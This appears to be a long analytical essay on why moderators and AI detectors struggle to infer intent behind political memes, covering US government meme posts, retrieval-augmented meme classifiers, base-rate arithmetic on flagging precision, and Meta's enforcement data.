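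Saul argues that figleaves work because most white Americans accept a rule that amounts to "Don't be racist" but interpret it narrowly. She draws on Jane Hill, who describes a popular belief that racism depends entirely on what an individual believes and intends. For people who hold that belief, any doubt about the speaker's intent is a reason to excuse the remark. Saul thinks listeners who accept enough of these excuses gradually change their idea of what a non-racist might say.

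Saul ran no experiment to test this theory. She cites experiments from 2010 to 2012 in which Nicholas Valentino and colleagues found that explicit racial appeals could influence racially resentful voters as much as implicit ones. That conflicts with Mendelberg's earlier results and fits the idea that standards have shifted. But the experiments did not test figleaves, and Saul notes that their appeals were milder than many of Trump's remarks.

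A figleaf doesn't prove that the speaker is racist, either. Saul points out that in some generations and subcultures, people say "I'm not a racist, but…" out of caution before any comment that involves race.

A poster can defend a meme by saying it was only a joke. This defense shows a weakness in any rule that forbids hateful intent, because a poster can escape the rule just by making people unsure what he meant.

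### Memes from official accounts

People who post memes anonymously rarely explain themselves. But since 2025, US government offices have been posting memes too, and reporters can ask them what they meant.

On 9 September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs US immigration enforcement, posted an AI-generated picture in the style of the *Transformers* films. Optimus Prime, a heroic robot that turns into a truck, wore DHS insignia and faced a bearded man in a head covering. The text included "Self-deport or find out" and "you don't know how to drive, Mr. Singh". *DHS 'Mr. Singh' post turns racist, accuses putting Sikh Americans at risk* (Mullick, 2026) reports that Sikh and Hindu organisations took the post as an attack on everyone named Singh, a very common name among Sikhs. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called it racist propaganda.

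DHS deleted the picture the next day. It then said the man was Harjinder Singh, a truck driver accused over a Florida crash that killed three people in August 2025, according to Open Magazine's *Who is 'Mr Singh'?*. The department also called the criticism "nonsensical drivel" and "faux outrage", as quoted by Kareem Shora, a former DHS civil rights official, in an essay for The Steady State, a group of retired security officials (*The Post Came Down. The Message Didn't*, 2026).

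The department's explanation could be true. A related DHS video had named Harjinder Singh among several drivers, so the people behind the campaign knew about him. But the picture gave no first name and did not mention the crash, so a viewer who hadn't followed the case saw only a Sikh-looking man with a Sikh surname. The video also named drivers called Beishekeev and Bozorov, and the staff did not make a picture about either of them. Both interpretations may be right, since somebody could have had one man in mind and also liked that the picture would suggest many others.

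DHS has faced similar complaints about its recruitment posts for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremism, alleged that the posts used white nationalist imagery and language. *ICE Recruitment Tweets Are So Racist* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) reports that DHS called its online tactics "bold and effective". That claim about results leaves open what the posts meant.

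At a congressional hearing in June 2026, the Democrat Shri Thanedar asked the DHS secretary, Markwayne Mullin, when the department would stop posting "bigoted and racist words and imagery". Mullin replied that Thanedar gave no facts, then attacked Democrats for supporting a man with a Nazi tattoo. Neither gave detailed evidence (Mullick, *Rep. Shri Thanedar and DHS secretary clash over 'racist' social media posts*, 2026). The posts continued, and at Halloween agencies and officials joked about immigration arrests, military threats and alleged fraud. Critics called the jokes inflammatory so close to the midterm elections (IBTimes UK, *US Goes Into 'Sh\*tposting' Overdrive*, 2026).

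Trump posted an AI image in April 2026 that showed him in a white tunic, with light shining from his hands as he healed a sick man. Conservative Christians accused him of blasphemy. He deleted it the next day and said that it showed him as a doctor. Few people will believe that, but his actual intent is hard to determine, partly because he didn't make the picture. In an interview by Glismann (2026), *„Wer nicht mitlacht, gehört nicht dazu"* (roughly, "If you don't laugh along, you don't belong"), the art historian Wolfgang Ullrich says that one of Trump's online supporters had already posted it in February. Ullrich thinks that official memes are mainly meant to fire up people who already agree, and that opponents' disgust adds to the fun.

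Newsom's office has copied Trump's style to mock it. *Democrats dig in with a new type of campaign against Trump* describes an AI-generated *Time* cover on which the governor wears a crown, captioned "Long Live the King". In another image, a muscular Newsom holds an American flag above the words "In Gavin We Trust". Publicly paid staff produce much of this work. Kuang (2026) reports in *Memes, podcasts and a 24-person comms team* that Newsom's communications team has doubled since 2020 and that Newsom may run for president in 2028.

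A columnist at TribLive called such images "propaganda posing as parody", arguing that people who keep seeing Newsom as Superman or beside Jesus will start to think of him as larger than life, and that his staff can always say they were joking. The columnist offers no evidence for the effect. But the criticism could still hold if the parody is sincere, because a picture can make fun of Trump's vanity and flatter Newsom at the same time. Abe Woodliff, who runs a meme account in the San Francisco Bay Area, complained to KQED instead that politics had become "just one person trying to dunk on another person".

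Newsom's spokesperson Lindsey Cobia did not deny using Trump's methods, but argued that the Trump administration uses them "to demean and belittle the powerless", while Newsom uses them against the powerful (Axios' *How trolling Trump became a strategy for Newsom*, 2025). The targets do differ, since a president can answer a joke about himself far more easily than a truck driver named Singh can answer the agency that handles deportations. We also learn more about the purpose of the images from her defence than from the images themselves. A program without information about Trump's posts would probably classify "In Gavin We Trust" as the work of a sincere admirer.

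### An argument that no detector can always recover intent

Cases like these suggest a general argument:

1. People can share the same post with opposite intents.
2. A detector sees only the post.
3. Therefore, no detector can always recover the intent.

If two people post the same file, one sincerely and the other mockingly, a detector that receives only the file has no basis for treating the posts differently, so it must get at least one of them wrong. A better model doesn't help, and a human moderator given only the file would have the same problem.

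Suppose 1,000 people post the lifeboat drawing. Of these, 600 sincerely fear newcomers and 400 are mocking that fear. The best rule that uses only the post is to call all of them sincere, which gives 400 errors. Guessing at random doesn't improve on this. If a program says "sincere" with probability *p*, its expected number of errors is

600(1 − *p*) + 400*p* = 600 − 200*p*

which is lowest when *p* = 1. A program that says "sincere" 60 percent of the time, to match the true proportion, would make 480 errors.

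Now suppose the moderator can also see whether each account usually posts in earnest or usually posts jokes.

| What the moderator knows | Sincere | Mocking | Best guess | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the post | 600 | 400 | Sincere | 400 |
| Account usually earnest | 475 | 25 | Sincere | 25 |
| Account usually joking | 125 | 375 | Mocking | 125 |

With this context, errors fall from 400 to 150 and accuracy rises from 60 to 85 percent. In general, one guesses the more common intent in each group, and the total number of errors is the number of posts with the less common intent, added up across groups.

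Extra context can never increase the total number of errors for a moderator who knows the true proportions, but it may not reduce it. If one group had contained 350 sincere and 150 mocking posters, and the other 250 of each, the best rule would still make 150 + 250 = 400 errors. The context carries some information here, since the first group is 70 percent sincere and the second 50 percent, but not enough to change the best guess in either group.

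### How strong the premises are

The first premise is true of some posts, such as Franklin's snake, and the court in Mackey's case thought it could be true of the vote-by-text memes. But one such post is enough for the argument to hold, so the argument doesn't show how common they are. If 1,000 lifeboat posts were the only ambiguous ones among 100,000, and a detector misjudged 400 of them but judged all the others correctly, it would still be 99.6 percent accurate. Nobody seems to have measured the real proportion, which would require asking a large sample of posters what they meant and getting honest answers.

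The phrase "opposite intents" is also too simple. The "Mr. Singh" picture may have had two targets, and Newsom's crown may have had two purposes. An office with two dozen staff may have no single intent if the person who made a picture thought it was funny and the person who approved it thought it would win votes. In such cases, there is no right answer for a detector to find.

The second premise is true of most tests that researchers use, but it is often false in moderation, because a platform knows which account posted the file, in which group, with what comment and in reply to whom. The Oversight Board used some of this context when it relied on an emoji to interpret the Two Buttons meme. The calculation above shows how much such context can matter.

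Replacing "the post" with "everything the detector can see" repairs the argument. Two neighbours with similar accounts could still post the lifeboat drawing in the same group on the same afternoon and mean opposite things by it. But the conclusion is now fairly modest, because the more information a platform has, the fewer such pairs there will be.

Deliberate deception is a bigger worry. Once people learn that moderators go easier on accounts that joke a lot, sincere extremists can start joking. Suppose 250 of the 475 sincere posters with earnest accounts do this. The earnest group now has 225 sincere and 25 mocking posters, and the joking group has 375 of each. The best rule makes 25 + 375 = 400 errors, so the context no longer helps. The Daily Stormer guide is evidence that some people plan their tone this carefully, though most posters surely don't.

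A detector can also give a probability instead of a verdict. If it estimates a 60 percent chance that a person who posts a lifeboat meme is sincere, and 600 of 1,000 such people are, the estimate is accurate. But it doesn't identify which people are sincere, and someone still has to decide what to do with each post.

### MemeTrace: adding context from the web

Shao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *MemeTrace*, tested how much outside information helps a model to explain a meme. Their system, from October 2026, receives only an image and writes a report with 11 fields, including what the meme is about, where it came from, who its audience is and what risks it poses. It works in stages:

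1. It extracts the text from the image.
2. It looks for similar memes in a local database of 21,305 entries from Know Your Meme.
3. A language model judges whether the evidence is good enough. If not, the system runs a reverse image search, which finds web pages that contain the same or a similar picture.
4. If there are still gaps, it searches the web by keyword, checks the results and refines its queries, for up to five rounds.
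5. It writes the report from the evidence it has collected.

The researchers collected 100 memes, some classic templates and others about recent events such as the 2024 US election. They compared MemeTrace with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which received the same instructions but no outside evidence. Three experts from the research team rated the reports without knowing which system had written them. For correctness, MemeTrace averaged 4.84 out of 5 and GPT-4o averaged 4.21.

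One of the memes was about the crash that DHS later cited to explain "Mr. Singh". GPT-4o read the headline about a migrant truck driver but didn't identify the incident. MemeTrace found Harjinder Singh's name and the date of the crash. Another meme showed a penguin negotiating with Trump in the Oval Office. GPT-4o described it as an absurd scene about trade, while MemeTrace found that Trump had announced tariffs on islands where only penguins and other wildlife live.

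Shao and colleagues tested which sources mattered by removing one at a time on 20 of the memes. Each score is the average of correctness and informativeness.

| Version | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Full MemeTrace | 4.85 |
| Without the local database | 4.39 |
| Without reverse image search | 4.32 |
| Without web search | 4.23 |
| GPT-4o alone | 3.96 |

Web search mattered most, although differences of a tenth of a point on 20 memes don't mean much. The raters agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.50 to 0.60 (1 is perfect agreement).

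Raters from the team might have favoured their own system, perhaps because they recognised its style, so two outside volunteers rated the reports on the same 20 memes, again without knowing which system had written them. They gave MemeTrace 4.79 and GPT-4o 3.96, almost the same as the team's scores. They gave GPT-4o with its built-in web search 4.59, so ordinary search achieved about three quarters of the improvement and MemeTrace's more elaborate design added the rest. A newer model would probably also score higher without search, because it would know about more of the events.

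These scores measure whether raters found each report factually accurate and complete, not whether the system identified the poster's intent. Nobody asked the posters what they had meant. MemeTrace's report on the crash meme describes it as satire of both political sides and gives a community such as Reddit or 4chan as its possible source. It also flags the meme as "disinformation", "sensitive" and "sarcasm", so a moderator has to work out how the post can be both an attempt to deceive and an obvious joke.

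A more basic limit is that MemeTrace searches for information about the image, not about the person who posted it. All 1,000 people in the lifeboat example would have uploaded the same image, so the system would not help a moderator tell them apart, and the best rule would still make 400 errors. To separate the two kinds of poster, the system would also need the post's comment, group and account history. It could still help a great deal with memes that moderators misunderstand because they don't know a reference.

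Shao and colleagues also count words such as "maybe" and "likely", and treat a lower number as a sign of quality. MemeTrace used 0.64 of these words per 100, compared with 1.42 for GPT-4o. Treating fewer as better makes sense for facts such as the date of a crash, but when the evidence about a poster's intent is mixed, "maybe" is the right word, and a system trained to avoid it would mislead the moderator.

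### When annotators disagree

Since researchers can seldom ask posters what they meant, most data sets record what annotators think they meant. Annotators often disagree, as they did about figurative language in FigMemes, and readers failed to recognize the sarcasm in more than a quarter of the sarcastic posts in PragMatch. Some of these disagreements and errors come from carelessness or a missed reference, but others depend on who the annotators are.

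In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked politically diverse Americans to rate the toxicity of written posts. More conservative annotators, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues compared raters who identified as African American, as LGBTQ, or as neither. The groups' ratings of comments about those identities differed significantly.

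Both studies used only text, so they don't measure how large these differences are for memes. The differences could well be larger, since a meme leaves more for the viewer to infer, and the Colbert study suggests the same.

The usual way to handle disagreement among annotators is a majority vote. If all five annotators call one meme hostile and only three call another hostile, both get the label "hostile" and a program learns to treat them alike. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2022) proposes training a program to predict each annotator's answer separately. The predictions share most of the program's internal workings and differ only in the last step. On seven text tasks, including hate speech, this did as well as or better than training on majority labels. The spread of the predictions also matched the annotators' disagreements better than the usual measures of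 uncertainty did, so a platform could use it to decide which posts a person should review.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) lets a platform choose whose predicted answers count, for example by including more people from the group that a post is about. When moderators and other practitioners chose their own juries, 14 percent of the decisions changed. Whoever recruits the annotators for a majority vote makes a similar choice, but it is easier to overlook.

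These methods keep information that a majority vote discards, which seems clearly worth doing for memes. But they predict how people will read a post, not what its author meant. If 70 percent of annotators read the lifeboat drawing as hostile, that doesn't mean there is a 70 percent chance that the poster is hostile, because the annotators all saw the same file and none of them knows him.

### Judging meaning or effect instead of intent

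Perhaps a platform doesn't need to know what the author meant. Its rules could instead depend on what the audience will foreseeably understand, or what the post will foreseeably cause. Shora makes a similar argument about "Mr. Singh". He writes that, whatever its intended target, the picture used the same shorthand of beard, turban and name that led a man to murder Balbir Singh Sodhi, a Sikh, four days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Oversight Board made a similar recommendation about implicit references in the Knin case.

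One advantage of a rule about foreseeable meaning is that a figleaf added later makes no difference unless it changes how people understand the post. Anglin's writers could not escape the rule by claiming to joke if most readers saw the hatred anyway. A platform can also test what a post means to its likely audience by asking a sample of them, whereas a survey cannot reveal the author's private thoughts. Disagreements among annotators become direct evidence about how the audience is likely to understand the post.

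But a platform would have to decide whose understanding counts. People who had followed the Florida crash might take the DHS picture to be about one driver, while many Sikhs took it to be about Sikhs in general. Averaging the two groups' interpretations would mostly ignore the Sikhs, who are a small minority and have the most to lose. If the target group decided instead, a politician's supporters could veto any joke about him.

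A post's effects are harder to judge than its meaning. In March 2026 the Colorado Information Analysis Center, a state office that shares intelligence among police forces, warned about the ICE recruitment posts. According to Sledge and Biddle, its analysts thought that violent white supremacists might see the posts as permission to attack people they took for immigrants, or might try to join ICE. Police can reasonably consider that risk, but the warning is a forecast about very few readers. A platform that removed everything a violent person might find encouraging would also remove a lot of ordinary political argument.

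A rule about foreseeable meaning is hardest on people who post in mockery. Suppose the 1,000 lifeboat posts all reach similar audiences, and most readers take the drawing as hostile. All 1,000 posts then have the same foreseeable meaning, so removing them all no longer counts as 400 errors, but it still silences 400 people who were on the other side of the argument. The rule can spare some of them if it considers who will see each post. A man whose friends all know that he campaigned to house the refugees can expect them to get the joke. Moderators would therefore still need context, but only the context that readers had, and not private messages like those in Mackey's case.

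The meaning readers can be expected to take from a post is a better test than the author's intent for deciding whether the post stays up. Intent still matters when the decision is about the author. Calling a post disinformation accuses its author of trying to deceive, so a platform that bans someone for it should have evidence that they meant to deceive.

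## How moderation systems handle these posts, and the errors they make

A platform can judge a post by its foreseeable meaning only if the context reaches the person or program that makes the decision. Large platforms check posts in several stages, and each stage has different information. The order varies and many posts skip stages, but the lifeboat drawing might go through these:

| Stage | Information it has | Information it lacks |
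|---|---|---|
| Image matching | The picture's fingerprint, and a list of fingerprints from earlier decisions | What the picture means, and who posted it |
| Text reading | "Plenty of room!" and the town's name, if the software reads them correctly | The picture that gives the words their point |
| Classifier | Picture, text and patterns from labelled examples | The council's decision to house refugees |
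| Vision-language model | Picture, text, a written rule and general knowledge | The group, the comments and the account's history, unless developers supply them |
| Human review | The post, the rule and often the local language | Time, and usually local news |
| Appeal | All of this, and sometimes the poster's explanation | A way to check the explanation |

### From image matching to appeal

Image matching compares the drawing's fingerprint with those of images that moderators have already judged. It is fast and works well for images that break the rules no matter who posts them. But of the 1,000 people who posted the lifeboat drawing, 400 were mocking the fear of newcomers. If a reviewer removed one hostile post and added its fingerprint to the list, the software would also remove those 400 people's posts. The Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024) explains that when the board rules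 on a post, Meta must consider applying the ruling to identical content with "parallel context". Image matching can find that content but can't check its context.

Searching for similar memes instead of exact copies carries the same risk. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SyRHM*, point out that such searches often return memes that look alike but mean opposite things. Their system describes the people, objects and relations in each meme and uses those descriptions in its search. This helped, but with small models SyRHM still classified only 60.3 percent of a set of US political memes correctly, compared with 51.8 percent for labeling every meme harmless.

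Many systems next extract the caption with optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of letters into text. In *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning*, Breiteneder, Masoudian and colleagues (2026) tested three free OCR tools on memes about COVID-19 and US politics. The tools had word error rates of 52, 55 and 81 percent. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct text, so a tool that reads "Plenty of room!" as "Plenty of roam!" has a rate of 33 percent.

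Errors like these affect every later stage that relies on the text. MOMENTA, a detector from 2021, sorted the COVID-19 memes into three levels of harm with an F1 of 52.1 when it had the correct text, but only 40.8 with text from the best of the three tools. Breiteneder and colleagues built a detector that depends less on text, and its F1 fell only from 54.2 to 50.0. It scored 51.1 with no text, so the misread text didn't help. Vision-language models can read captions directly from the image without a separate OCR tool, but a model that misses the small lettering on the lifeboat's hull still lacks the only clue to which town it is.

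The classifier then reduces the post to a score, say 0.55. The score reflects how closely the drawing resembles harmful memes in the training data. In Saha and colleagues' tests, detectors trained on one collection often did badly on another. The score doesn't show whether the classifier reacted to the crowded boat, the caption or a drawing style common among its harmful examples.

A vision-language model can take more into account if developers give it the platform's rule, the name of the discussion group, the comments and the poster's recent posts. With only the image, it has no more evidence about the poster than the classifier had. A web search like MemeTrace's might find the council's decision, but not what this poster thinks of it.

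A human reviewer may live in another country and never have heard of the council. Local knowledge isn't always enough, since the reviewers who left the Knin cartoon up all spoke Croatian. An appeal may give the poster his first chance to explain himself, but by then he knows which explanation would save his post. The comments he wrote before anyone objected are better evidence of what he meant.

### Why most flags can be wrong

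Even a fairly accurate classifier makes many mistakes when harmful memes are rare. Suppose people post 1,000,000 memes, of which 10,000 (1 percent) are harmful. A classifier with 80 percent recall catches 8,000 of those. If its false-positive rate is 10 percent, it also flags 99,000 of the 990,000 harmless memes. Only 8,000 of its 107,000 flags are then correct, a precision of about 7.5 percent.

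| | 1% harmful, 10% false-positive rate | 1% harmful, 1% false-positive rate | 0.1% harmful, 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful memes caught | 8,000 | 8,000 | 800 |
| Harmless memes flagged | 99,000 | 9,900 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 7.5% | 44.7% | 7.4% |

Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its original value raises precision to 44.7 percent. But if harmful memes are also one-tenth as common, precision falls to 7.4 percent, erasing the improvement.

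The last column may be closer to reality for some rules. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the prevalence of violating posts, meaning their share of content views, on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. It was 0.07 to 0.08 percent for adult nudity and sexual activity, and 0.20 to 0.21 percent for violent and graphic content. These figures don't measure harmful memes specifically, and the share will be higher in some groups than others.

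Having a person review every flagged meme reduces wrongful removals, but can still leave most removals mistaken. The trained annotators in the Hateful Memes Challenge were right about 85 percent of the time. If reviewers do equally well on the 107,000 flagged memes, they will confirm 6,800 of the 8,000 harmful ones and wrongly remove 14,850 of the 99,000 harmless ones, raising precision from 7.5 to 31 percent. With the better classifier, whose false-positive rate is 1 percent, the same reviewers would reach 82 percent precision.

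Reviewing the 107,000 flags at 30 seconds each would also take nearly 900 hours. A company that can't pay for that much review may let software close some of the cases.

### What moving the threshold trades

A platform can reduce false alarms without a better classifier by flagging only memes with higher scores, but it then misses more harmful memes. The table shows how this might work for an invented classifier and the same million memes, 10,000 of them harmful.

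| Threshold | Harmful memes caught | Harmless memes flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,000 | 99,000 | 7.5% |
| Medium | 6,000 | 19,800 | 23.3% |
| High | 3,000 | 990 | 75.2% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches 3,000 more harmful memes but also flags 18,810 more harmless ones, or about six for each extra harmful meme caught. Lowering it again, from medium to low, catches another 2,000 and flags about 40 more harmless memes for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to flagged posts. It may be reasonable to have reviewers quickly check 40 harmless memes to find one threat of violence, but it would be absurd to remove that many to catch one rude joke. A platform can therefore limit automatic removal to posts that score above a high threshold and send those with middling scores to human reviewers.

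No threshold can separate the two lifeboat posters, whose identical files get the same score.

General vision-language models can also flag memes sparingly or readily, even when nobody sets a numerical threshold. In *MemeLogos*, Gu, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on the MemeMind collection. Its precision was 87.0 percent and its recall 57.4 percent, so it was usually right when it called a meme harmful but missed more than two in five harmful memes. It also leaned towards missing harm on MuPHI.

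GPT-5.5's 87 percent precision on the MemeMind test isn't enough to justify automatic removal, because precision falls when harmful memes are rarer. Judging from the published scores, about 43 percent of the test memes were harmful, and GPT-5.5 must have flagged about 6.5 percent of the harmless ones. At the same rates, among a million memes of which 1 percent are harmful, it would catch about 5,700 harmful memes and flag about 65,000 harmless ones, a precision of 8 percent. Everyday memes are probably easier to clear than those in a test collection, so the real figure should be higher, but the test results don't show how much higher.

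### Retrieving warnings, facts and rules

Researchers have tried to reduce these errors by giving a model relevant notes before it classifies a post. PatMD (October 2025) provides warnings about likely mistakes, KID (January 2026) provides background facts, and MemeLogos (October 2026) provides general rules about harm. The table shows one result for each.

| Method | Model | Test and measure | Without the notes | With them |
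|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatMD | GPT-4o | Five tasks on harmful and sarcastic memes, macro-F1 | 69.4 | 74.7 |
| KID | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, with extra training | Hateful Memes, accuracy | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| MemeLogos | Qwen3-VL 8B | MemeMind, accuracy | 73.2 | 87.0 |

The tests and models differ, so the table doesn't show which method is best.

**PatMD.** Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit*, used GPT-4o to write a warning for each meme in a labelled collection. The warning explains why a model might wrongly flag a harmless meme or miss the harm in a harmful one. Wang and colleagues call these warnings patterns of misjudgement, but most are GPT-4o's predictions of possible mistakes, not records of actual ones.

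GPT-4o also describes each meme on four levels: its broad topic, its subject, the technique it uses and how it applies that technique. When a new meme arrives, the system searches for older ones with similar pictures, text and descriptions. It adds 0.1 to the similarity score for each level that matches, starting with the broad topic and stopping at the first mismatch. In one example, two memes used the word "vegetable" to insult disabled people but otherwise looked different. Their similarity score was 0.55 from picture and text alone, and 0.95 after adding 0.1 for each of the four matching levels. The system then gives the model the warnings from the two closest memes.

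Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 8.3 F1 points, although the six models in their results gained an average of 7.3. InternVL3 14B scored 59.4 without warnings, 66.9 with warnings from randomly chosen memes and 70.9 with the full method, so nearly two thirds of its gain came without matching the warnings to the meme. The prompt also makes the model analyse the meme before it uses the warnings, which may have helped.

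PatMD raised the same model's accuracy from 67.0 to 72.6 percent on 500 new political memes posted on X between April and July 2025. Labeling every meme harmless would have been 60 percent accurate.

PatMD failed on a meme satirising Donald Trump that was labelled offensive in the test data. The search returned a relevant warning, that a model may overlook offensive content framed as satire, but the model still called the meme harmless. Wang and colleagues think it gave too much weight to the satire and to Trump's status as a public figure. The answer is wrong according to the label, but a platform that exempts satire might want it, whichever party the politician belonged to. A warning can prompt a model to look again at satire, but the platform still has to decide how much ridicule of politicians its rules should allow.

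In *KID*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to describe each meme and insert a background fact directly after the person or object it concerns. One meme shows a Corona beer bottle with text that hints at the coronavirus. The inserted fact identifies the beer and its maker, which helps the model recognise that the target is a company. They then trained a smaller model on the expanded descriptions.

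Two facts per meme usually worked best. On Hateful Memes, accuracy rose from 83.4 percent with none to 85.4 with two, then fell to 83.6 with five, probably because the extra facts were distractions. On four other tasks, putting the facts in a glossary at the end instead of beside the relevant words lowered macro-F1 by about 3 points.

The gain was much larger on abusive memes in Bengali, where accuracy rose from 76.1 to 90.3 percent, presumably because the small model started with less information about Bengali culture. KID did worse than an earlier method at identifying the targets of COVID-19 memes, with a macro-F1 of 65.5 compared with 69.7. On Hateful Memes, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 85.3 percent on its own when given a few examples, almost the same as KID.

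Accurate background information can also mislead. Li and colleagues give a sample note saying that far-right groups often use Pepe the Frog. That note could lead a moderation system to wrongly flag a Pepe meme posted by a protester in Hong Kong, where the pro-democracy movement also used the character.

In MemeLogos, Gu and colleagues turned labelled memes into 2,541 general rules, such as one against humour that makes non-consensual sex seem normal. Each rule records the visible features, technique, target, effect and verdict that a group of memes share. A graph links rules with similar features, and also links similar rules that have opposite verdicts.

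The model first interprets a new meme on its own. It then picks out the meme's main features, retrieves up to three rules each for harmful and harmless memes, and compares its interpretation with both sets before deciding. When Gu and colleagues supplied the rules without this comparison, accuracy fell to 64.6 percent, below the 73.2 percent the model achieved with no rules.

The rules also helped with memes about LGBTQ+ issues from another collection, raising accuracy from 64.7 to 77.5 percent. This is encouraging because many trained detectors do badly on unfamiliar memes.

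MemeLogos catches more harmful memes than GPT-5.5 partly because it flags more memes overall. Its recall on MemeMind was 87.1 percent, but the published scores imply that it flagged about 13 percent of harmless memes, twice GPT-5.5's rate. If 1 percent of a million memes were harmful, MemeLogos would catch about 3,000 more of them than GPT-5.5 but also flag about 65,000 more harmless ones. It may flag more because Gu and colleagues kept a rule for identifying harmful memes even if only one meme supported it, but required three for a rule identifying harmless ones.

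Methods that retrieve warnings, facts or rules help a model interpret what is in a meme, but none of them retrieves anything about the person who posted it.

### A Holocaust-denial meme that stayed up for three years

Moderation can also fail for reasons other than misinterpretation. In September 2020 an Instagram user posted a picture of Squidward, from the children's cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, with a speech bubble headed "Fun Facts About The Holocaust". The text questioned whether six million Jews could have died and claimed that the chimneys at Auschwitz were built after the war. Unlike the lifeboat drawing, the meme had its false claims written out in plain English.

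| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September 2020 | The user posts the meme. |
| 7 October 2020 | A human reviewer leaves it up. |
| 12 October 2020 | Meta explicitly bans Holocaust denial. |
| 25 May 2023 | Another reviewer leaves it up after a new report. |
| May 2023 | The person who made that report appeals, and software closes the appeal. |
| After the Oversight Board takes the case | Meta admits the mistake and removes the meme. |
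| 23 January 2024 | The board publishes its ruling. |

Users reported the meme six times. Two reports went to human reviewers. For the other four, automated systems either found no violation or closed the report without review. Meta had introduced automatic closure in 2020, when the pandemic left it with fewer reviewers. It was still closing reports this way in May 2023, after the World Health Organization had declared the emergency over.

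Nobody knows why the second reviewer left the meme up, because Meta doesn't require reviewers to give reasons when they find no violation. When they do find Holocaust denial, they record it only as "hate speech". Meta therefore couldn't tell the Oversight Board how accurately it enforced its ban on Holocaust denial. The board recommended more detailed labels, which could also provide better training examples for classifiers.

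The poster told the board that he or she was a comedian who parodied the far right. The board found no evidence of this in the post. The meme repeated typical denial claims without exaggerating them, and the hashtags seemed designed to reach more people. The poster had also insisted, in reply to critics, that the claims were "real history". This comment is the strongest evidence against parody, because a parodist whose readers have missed the joke has little reason to tell them it is true.

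The meme had fewer than 500 views, but the case is important because six reports and an appeal failed to correct a fairly easy decision. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the board chooses cases that raise wider problems.

### Meta's policy changes and error figures

In January 2025 Meta decided to do less automated moderation. It would still search for illegal and very serious violations but rely more on user reports for less severe ones, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). It also relaxed its hate speech rules and announced that Community Notes would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States. The company estimated that one or two in ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes.

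The change should spare many ambiguous jokes. It also means that a hostile meme may never be reported in a group where everyone agrees with it, while a mocking post may get dozens of reports because it annoys its targets. The EFF, a US digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused mistakes, and hoped the company would apply the looser rules evenly, not just to heated US political topics (EFF, 2025).

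Meta later reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about 50 percent between the end of 2024 and early 2025. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that the company did not explain how it had calculated this figure. The number of mistakes can halve because a platform removes half as much. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta removed 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, objects that the new rules changed what counts as hate speech. If a platform permits a kind of meme it used to forbid, leaving such memes up no longer counts as an error.

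Since late 2025, Meta has published its enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct.

| Period | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | more than 90% | more than 87% |
| End of the first half of 2026 | about 91% | about 92% |

These figures cover all kinds of content, so they may hide poor results on memes. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, including 50 ambiguous memes. If only 20 of the meme removals are correct but 893 of the other 950 are, overall precision is still 91 percent. The figures also don't measure recall, so the Squidward meme would not have lowered Meta's precision during the years it stayed up.

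The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish error rates for their automated tools in each official EU language and the number of decisions they reverse after complaints. Meta (2025) published such a report for Facebook, covering January to June 2025. But the law doesn't require separate figures for memes. Counts of reversed decisions also leave out decisions that nobody complained about, so a low number may mean that the moderators were right or that people didn't complain.

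Meta is giving large language models more of its moderation work. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a test in which these models detected fake celebrity accounts better than the company's existing software and human reviewers. Meta planned to move to such models over the next few years and keep people for the most sensitive and difficult decisions. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that Meta had begun deploying them by March 2026. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, Meta says its new systems found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes.

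These results are impressive, but the tasks mostly have a definite answer, such as whether an account belongs to the celebrity. People who know all the facts can still disagree about the lifeboat. Meta also began using AI to measure how much violating content remains on its platforms. If the measuring model misclassifies the same memes as the enforcing model, its figures will make enforcement look better than it is. Ordinary software faults also cause errors, and late in 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

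### Removal, labels, reduced reach and added context

A platform that can't tell what a poster meant doesn't have to choose between deleting the post and ignoring it. It can attach a label, show the post to fewer people or add information underneath. These responses have different effects on the two lifeboat posters:

| Response | If the poster fears newcomers | If the poster mocks that fear |
|---|---|---|
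| Removal | Nobody else sees the post, and nobody can answer it | The platform silences a critic of the fear |
| Label, such as "Missing context" | Readers learn that something is missing | Readers may think the platform is accusing the poster |
| Reduced reach | Fewer people see the post | Fewer people see the joke, and the poster may not know why |
| Added context | Readers learn that the town has 300 empty homes for 12 families | The same figures support the joke |

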